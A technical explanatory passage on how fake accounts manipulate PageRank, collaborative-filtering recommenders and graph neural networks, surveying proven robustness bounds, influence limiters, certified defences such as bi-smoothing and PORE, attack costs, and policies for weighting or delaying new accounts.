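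Let N be the number of nodes, k the number of fakes, and L the PageRank that flows to the attacker's node from genuine ones. If the node and its fakes link only to each other, the node's PageRank is about

[L + (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N] / (1 − c²).

The formula treats L as fixed, which Du and colleagues showed isn't exactly true. If a node starts with the average PageRank of 1/N, one fake account raises its score to about 4.1 times the average, and 100 raise it to about 50 times. Each further fake adds 0.46 times the average, so the attacker's score has no useful limit.

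The extra fakes help because the walker sometimes jumps to them at random. If the walker jumps only to trusted nodes, the second term disappears, and fakes can multiply the attacker's score by at most 1/(1 − c²), or about 3.6, however many there are. To gain more, the attacker has to raise L by getting links from genuine nodes. Pinterest's Pixie has a similar protection, since its walks always return to pins the user has viewed.

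Starting a ranking from a few trusted nodes also changes how honest nodes rank, because those far from every trusted node score low. Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, call this effect distortion and study the tradeoff between limiting it and resisting spam. They prove that a rule called Min-PPR does both well. It takes the lowest of several Personalized PageRank scores, each with a different starting point, so an attacker who gets close to one starting point gains little.

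### When the share of false ratings is limited

Recommenders have no trusted node to start from, but they can check their predictions against what each user later does. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2018, first published in 2009), Yan and Van Roy prove a limit for what they call linear recommenders. Such a recommender learns a probability for every possible set of tastes. If it learns from two groups of users together, it learns the average of what it would have learned from each group alone, weighted by group size.

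Let r be the share of profiles that are fake and n the number of products a user has rated. Then

distortion ≤ (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r)).

Distortion here is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the fake profiles. This divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

To prove the bound, let P be the probability that the recommender would give to a user's whole sequence of ratings if it had learned only from honest profiles, and Q the probability it gives after learning from all of them. Since honest profiles make up a share 1 − r of the data, Q is at least (1 − r)P, so ln(P/Q) is at most ln(1/(1 − r)). The divergence for the sequence is the average of ln(P/Q), and it equals the sum of the divergences for the n single predictions. That sum is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)) however many ratings the user gives,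 and the average per prediction is at most ln(1/(1 − r))/n, which shrinks as the user rates more. Intuitively, each rating that contradicts the fake profiles makes the recommender rely on them less.

For a recommender that predicts whether a user will like a product, the bound implies that the share of correct predictions falls by at most

√(ln(1/(1 − r)) / 2n).

Suppose the recommender is right 80% of the time without an attack, and 10% of profiles are fake. After 22 ratings the largest possible loss is √(0.105/44), or 0.049, so the recommender is still right at least 75% of the time on average. The table shows how many ratings each user must supply to keep the loss to five percentage points.

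| Share of profiles that are fake | Ratings needed from each user |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 50% | 139 |
| 90% | 461 |

The bound holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and every honest rating. But it assumes that the user's tastes resemble those in the honest data, and it applies only to linear recommenders and, with enough data, some others that behave like them. It doesn't generally apply to neural recommenders such as LightGCN.

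Recommenders that copy a user's nearest neighbours don't have this kind of bound either. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which all honest users agree but each has left some products unrated. The attacker copies every honest profile and fills the gaps with wrong ratings, so half the data is fake. However many products a new user rates, a third of the closest profiles are wrong about every second product, and the typical error stays at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a linear recommender with the same share of fake data, the bound after 100 ratings is 0.06.

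They also tested the idea on Netflix ratings from 4,000 users, adding 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles that promoted half of the 500 films. The two recommenders that at least approximately met the conditions stayed below the theoretical limit, but the nearest-neighbour recommender far exceeded it.

The guarantee limits the average change in predictions over all the products a user rates, so it is weakest against a seller with one product, the attacker discussed most often in this reference. With 10% fake profiles, the attacker could in principle concentrate all of the permitted change on a single prediction and move it by up to 0.23, no matter how many other products the user has rated. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they can't guarantee the prediction for any particular product.

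The theorem does not guarantee that r is small. An attacker who wants 10% of all profiles needs one fake for every nine honest users. At the earlier illustrative price of $2.58 to $12.90 per useful account, those fakes would cost about $2,900 to $14,300 on a service with 10,000 honest users, and $290,000 to $1.4 million on a service with a million.

### Making accounts earn their influence

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a 2008 summary of their work, limit the damage from each account instead of relying on a small share of fakes. Their influence limiter works separately for each user who receives recommendations, whom they call the target:

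1. When another account rates an item, the limiter records how far that rating moved the prediction for the target.
2. If the target later rates the same item, the limiter checks whether the move made the prediction better or worse, and credits or debits the account.
3. It scales down the account's next rating so that, even if that rating turns out to be as harmful as possible, the account's total harm can't exceed its total help by more than c/n.

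With n fake accounts, the attacker can therefore do at most c of net damage, summed over all items. The platform chooses c and n. If it sets c = 1 and n = 1,000, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.001. An attacker who controls 10,000 accounts can do ten times the planned damage, so the protection weakens gradually instead of failing at once.

Honest newcomers start with the same tiny allowance, so the system discards most of the information in their first ratings. Their influence can grow quickly, though, because accounts with larger allowances get more credit for each useful rating. If an honest account's allowance doubled with every useful rating, it would take ten ratings to grow from 0.001 to 1, and 20 to grow from 0.000001 to 1. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest account grows no faster than log(n/c).

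They also prove that no other design can do much better. A recommender can't distinguish an informed account from a lucky guesser until it has seen many ratings. If 1,000 accounts guess at random whether the target will like each item, about one of them will be right ten times in a row. With a million accounts, about one will be right 20 times. The more fakes a platform wants to withstand, the longer the track record it must require before trusting an account. If the number of fakes has no limit, a recommender with this kind of guarantee must discard all information from honest users.

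The limiter counts only the immediate effect of a rating on the prediction. A rating can also mislead the algorithm about later items, which Resnick and Sami left to future work. Bought and stolen accounts are also a problem, because an account that gave good ratings for years has earned a large allowance, and whoever takes it over can use that allowance to do harm. The net damage stays within the limit because the original owner's earlier help is subtracted from the harm, but users still receive the bad recommendations.

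### Certificates from random deletion

None of these theorems covers a GNN, whose output can depend on its input in complicated ways. Robustness certificates avoid this problem by treating the model as a black box and changing its input. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) was the first general certificate for node classification against injection attacks. It makes many copies of the graph and randomly deletes nodes and links from each. The model classifies the target in every copy, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.

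A fake account can affect a copy only if both the account and a link that connects it to the target survive. Suppose that the model looks only at direct neighbours, that each fake has one link to the target, and that the target itself always stays. If each copy deletes nodes with probability a and links with probability b, a given fake remains connected with probability

q = (1 − a)(1 − b).

The chance that none of k fakes remains connected is (1 − q)^k. Those copies look just like copies of the clean graph. If the model gives the right answer in a share P of clean copies, it must still do so in at least P(1 − q)^k of the attacked ones. With two possible answers, the verdict can't change as long as

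P(1 − q)^k > 1/2.

The argument doesn't depend on the fake accounts' data, so it holds even if the attacker can choose any values. In the toy detector from the first section, one account with an extreme value could reverse any verdict.

Deleting more of the graph makes q smaller but also leaves the model with less evidence, so P falls. Suppose the target has 100 neighbours, 80 pointing to the right answer and 20 to the wrong one. The model predicts the majority answer among the neighbours that survive deletion, and if there is a tie, it picks either answer with equal probability.

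| Nodes and links deleted | Neighbours left on average | Clean copies with the right answer | Fakes certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of each | 25 | Over 99% | 2 |
| 80% of each | 4 | 89% | 14 |
| 90% of each | 1 | 70% | 33 |
| 95% of each | 0.25 | 57% | 49 |

The certificate can never cover 60 fake accounts, however much the platform deletes, because 60 more wrong neighbours would produce a tie. A simple majority vote on the full graph would withstand 59. Random deletion adds no evidence about the target, but it makes it possible to prove something about a model whose behaviour nobody can analyse directly.

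For the same reason, the certificate is of little use for accounts with few links. If a target has only three neighbours, no setting can certify it against three fakes, even if all three neighbours support the correct prediction. Copies with almost no links also lack most of the graph information that made PinSage so much better than a model without a graph. A platform that relies on these copies loses part of the benefit of using a GNN, and has to run the model thousands of times per account to estimate P reliably.

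Real certificates have to cover models with several rounds of message passing, in which a fake account can also affect the target through the target's neighbours. They therefore assume a limit on the number of links per fake account as well as on the number of fake accounts.

A certificate for one target assumes that the attacker uses every fake account against it. Suppose there are 100 targets, and the attacker has ten fakes with one link each and needs three of them to change a verdict. The attacker could change any single verdict, so no target can be certified on its own. But the attacker can change at most three verdicts at once, so at least 97 will hold, although we can't know in advance which ones. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) uses this limit to raise the share of verdicts guaranteed to hold from 0% to 81.2% on the Citeseer citation network,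 with fakes equal to 5% of the graph.

Certificates published in 2025, such as *AGNNCert*, avoid random sampling. They use a fixed rule to divide the graph into many parts, so that one injected node can affect only one part, and a model votes on each part. If 80 of 100 parts vote for the right answer and 20 for the wrong one, each fake can switch at most one vote, which narrows the lead of 60 by two, so 29 fakes cannot change the result. Dividing the graph has much the same drawback as deletion, because each model uses only a small part of the graph.

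### A guarantee that leaves room for one product

Most defences for recommenders have no proven guarantee. In a 2024 survey of poisoning, Wang and colleagues sorted 46 papers on defence into methods that filter out suspicious data and methods that make training more robust. Both kinds can fail against a new attack. *PORE* (2023) provides a guarantee by training many recommenders, each on a small random group of users, and combining their suggestions.

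The protection depends on how many groups contain no fakes. On a service with 6,040 users, like MovieLens-1M, the approximate shares are as follows.

| Users in each group | Groups with no fakes, 3 fake accounts | Groups with no fakes, 60 fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 82% |
| 200 | 90% | 13% |

Small groups give strong protection, but a recommender that has learned from 20 people knows little about most films.

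PORE guarantees that at least a certain number of the items a user would have seen without an attack will stay on the user's list. This suits a platform that fears an attempt to ruin its recommendations in general. It helps less against a seller who only wants to get one product onto the list, because even if nine of ten items are guaranteed to stay, that product may take the tenth place.

### What a certified budget costs to exceed

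At the same illustrative prices, $1,000 would buy between 77 and 387 useful accounts, which is more than the number certified in any row of the deletion table. The 33 accounts in the table's third row would cost $85 to $426. The version of Citeseer that NIPA used has 2,110 papers, so 5% is 105 nodes, which would cost about $270 to $1,350 if papers were accounts. A small business could afford that, even though 5% of the graph sounds like a generous budget.

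On large services, a percentage can overstate how many fake accounts an attacker needs. Adding 5% to VK's graph would take 9.7 million fake accounts and cost at least $25 million, but an attacker with one target needs only enough fakes to outweigh that target's neighbours.

A certificate for k nodes guarantees that k fake accounts can't change the model's output, but it doesn't limit how many the attacker can add. On a follow network where registration is cheap and the model treats every follow as a two-way link, nothing stops the attacker from adding more, and the certificate shows only that they need more than k. The same certificate can be very useful where something outside the model limits the number of fakes, such as administrators who create every account, a proof-of-personhood check, or the target's consent to each friend request. If the target accepts about one stranger in five,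 as users did on Facebook in 2011, an attacker would need about 170 accounts to get 33 accepted, and many people would become suspicious long before receiving that many requests.

### Weighting, capping and delaying newcomers

A platform can also create such a limit by giving less influence to accounts that are new or easy to create, but every way of doing this treats some honest people worse.

**Charging for entry.** In Loiseau's model, players meet in random pairs. Two who cooperate get 1 each, while one who cheats a cooperator gets 2. A cheat loses their reputation but can return under a new name, which is called whitewashing. An entry fee of 1 removes the advantage, since a player who cheats and re-enters every round keeps only 2 − 1 = 1, the same as a cooperator gets. An honest player who stays for 100 rounds pays 1% of their earnings, but one who stays for a single round keeps nothing.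 Traupman says sign-up costs must stay low enough not to deter legitimate users. Yan and Van Roy expect that asking for a credit card would drive people away from services that don't handle payments, such as YouTube.

A recommender can give purchases more weight than clicks, and a social network can give accepted requests more weight than one-sided follows. This makes influential attack edges harder to create, because the attacker must buy something or get a real user to accept a request. It also reduces the use of evidence from clicks and one-sided follows. Yan and Van Roy note that page views are much more plentiful than purchases and may improve recommendations. Customers who browse a lot but buy little would have less influence on the shop's recommendations, and a small seller's new product would look irrelevant until somebody bought it.

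**Delaying entry into the graph.** Suppose a platform removes 2% of the remaining fake accounts each day, and each fake costs $1.29 to create. If new accounts have no influence for 30 days, 55% of the fakes survive the wait, which raises the cost per surviving account to $2.36. After 90 days, 16% survive, at $7.95 each. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because fakes that survive their first hours tend to last, and dormant accounts are hard to spot. Honest new users would also have to wait, and until the delay ended they would get weak recommendations, like VK users who aren't yet in its graph.

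**Capping the influence of all new accounts together.** This is the only one of these rules that gives a guarantee for any number of fakes. In the toy detector, let the established accounts around a target have a total weight of d and the value +1, and let all newer accounts share a weight of at most 0.2d. Even if every new account has the value −1, the score can't fall below

(d − 0.2d) / (d + 0.2d) = 0.67.

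A limit on each new account separately wouldn't achieve this, because the attacker could register more of them.

An attacker can also use the shared cap to take away nearly all the influence of honest newcomers. With d = 100, the new accounts share a weight of 20. Ten honest newcomers could each have a full weight of 1, but if 990 fakes join them, each newcomer's weight drops to 0.02. The fakes can't change the verdict, but this might suit someone who wants to keep a rival's first customers from being heard. The cap stops applying once accounts count as established, so an attacker can also wait, or buy accounts that are already old enough.

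New items need a separate rule, because a product with no established buyers would never gain any under these rules. A shop can show each new item to a small random sample of established customers and use their response to decide whether to show it more widely. An attacker's accounts then matter only if they fall into the sample. If 1% of eligible accounts are fake, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them, and a seller can't increase that number by directing more clicks at the product. The drawback is that customers in the sample see more products they don't want.
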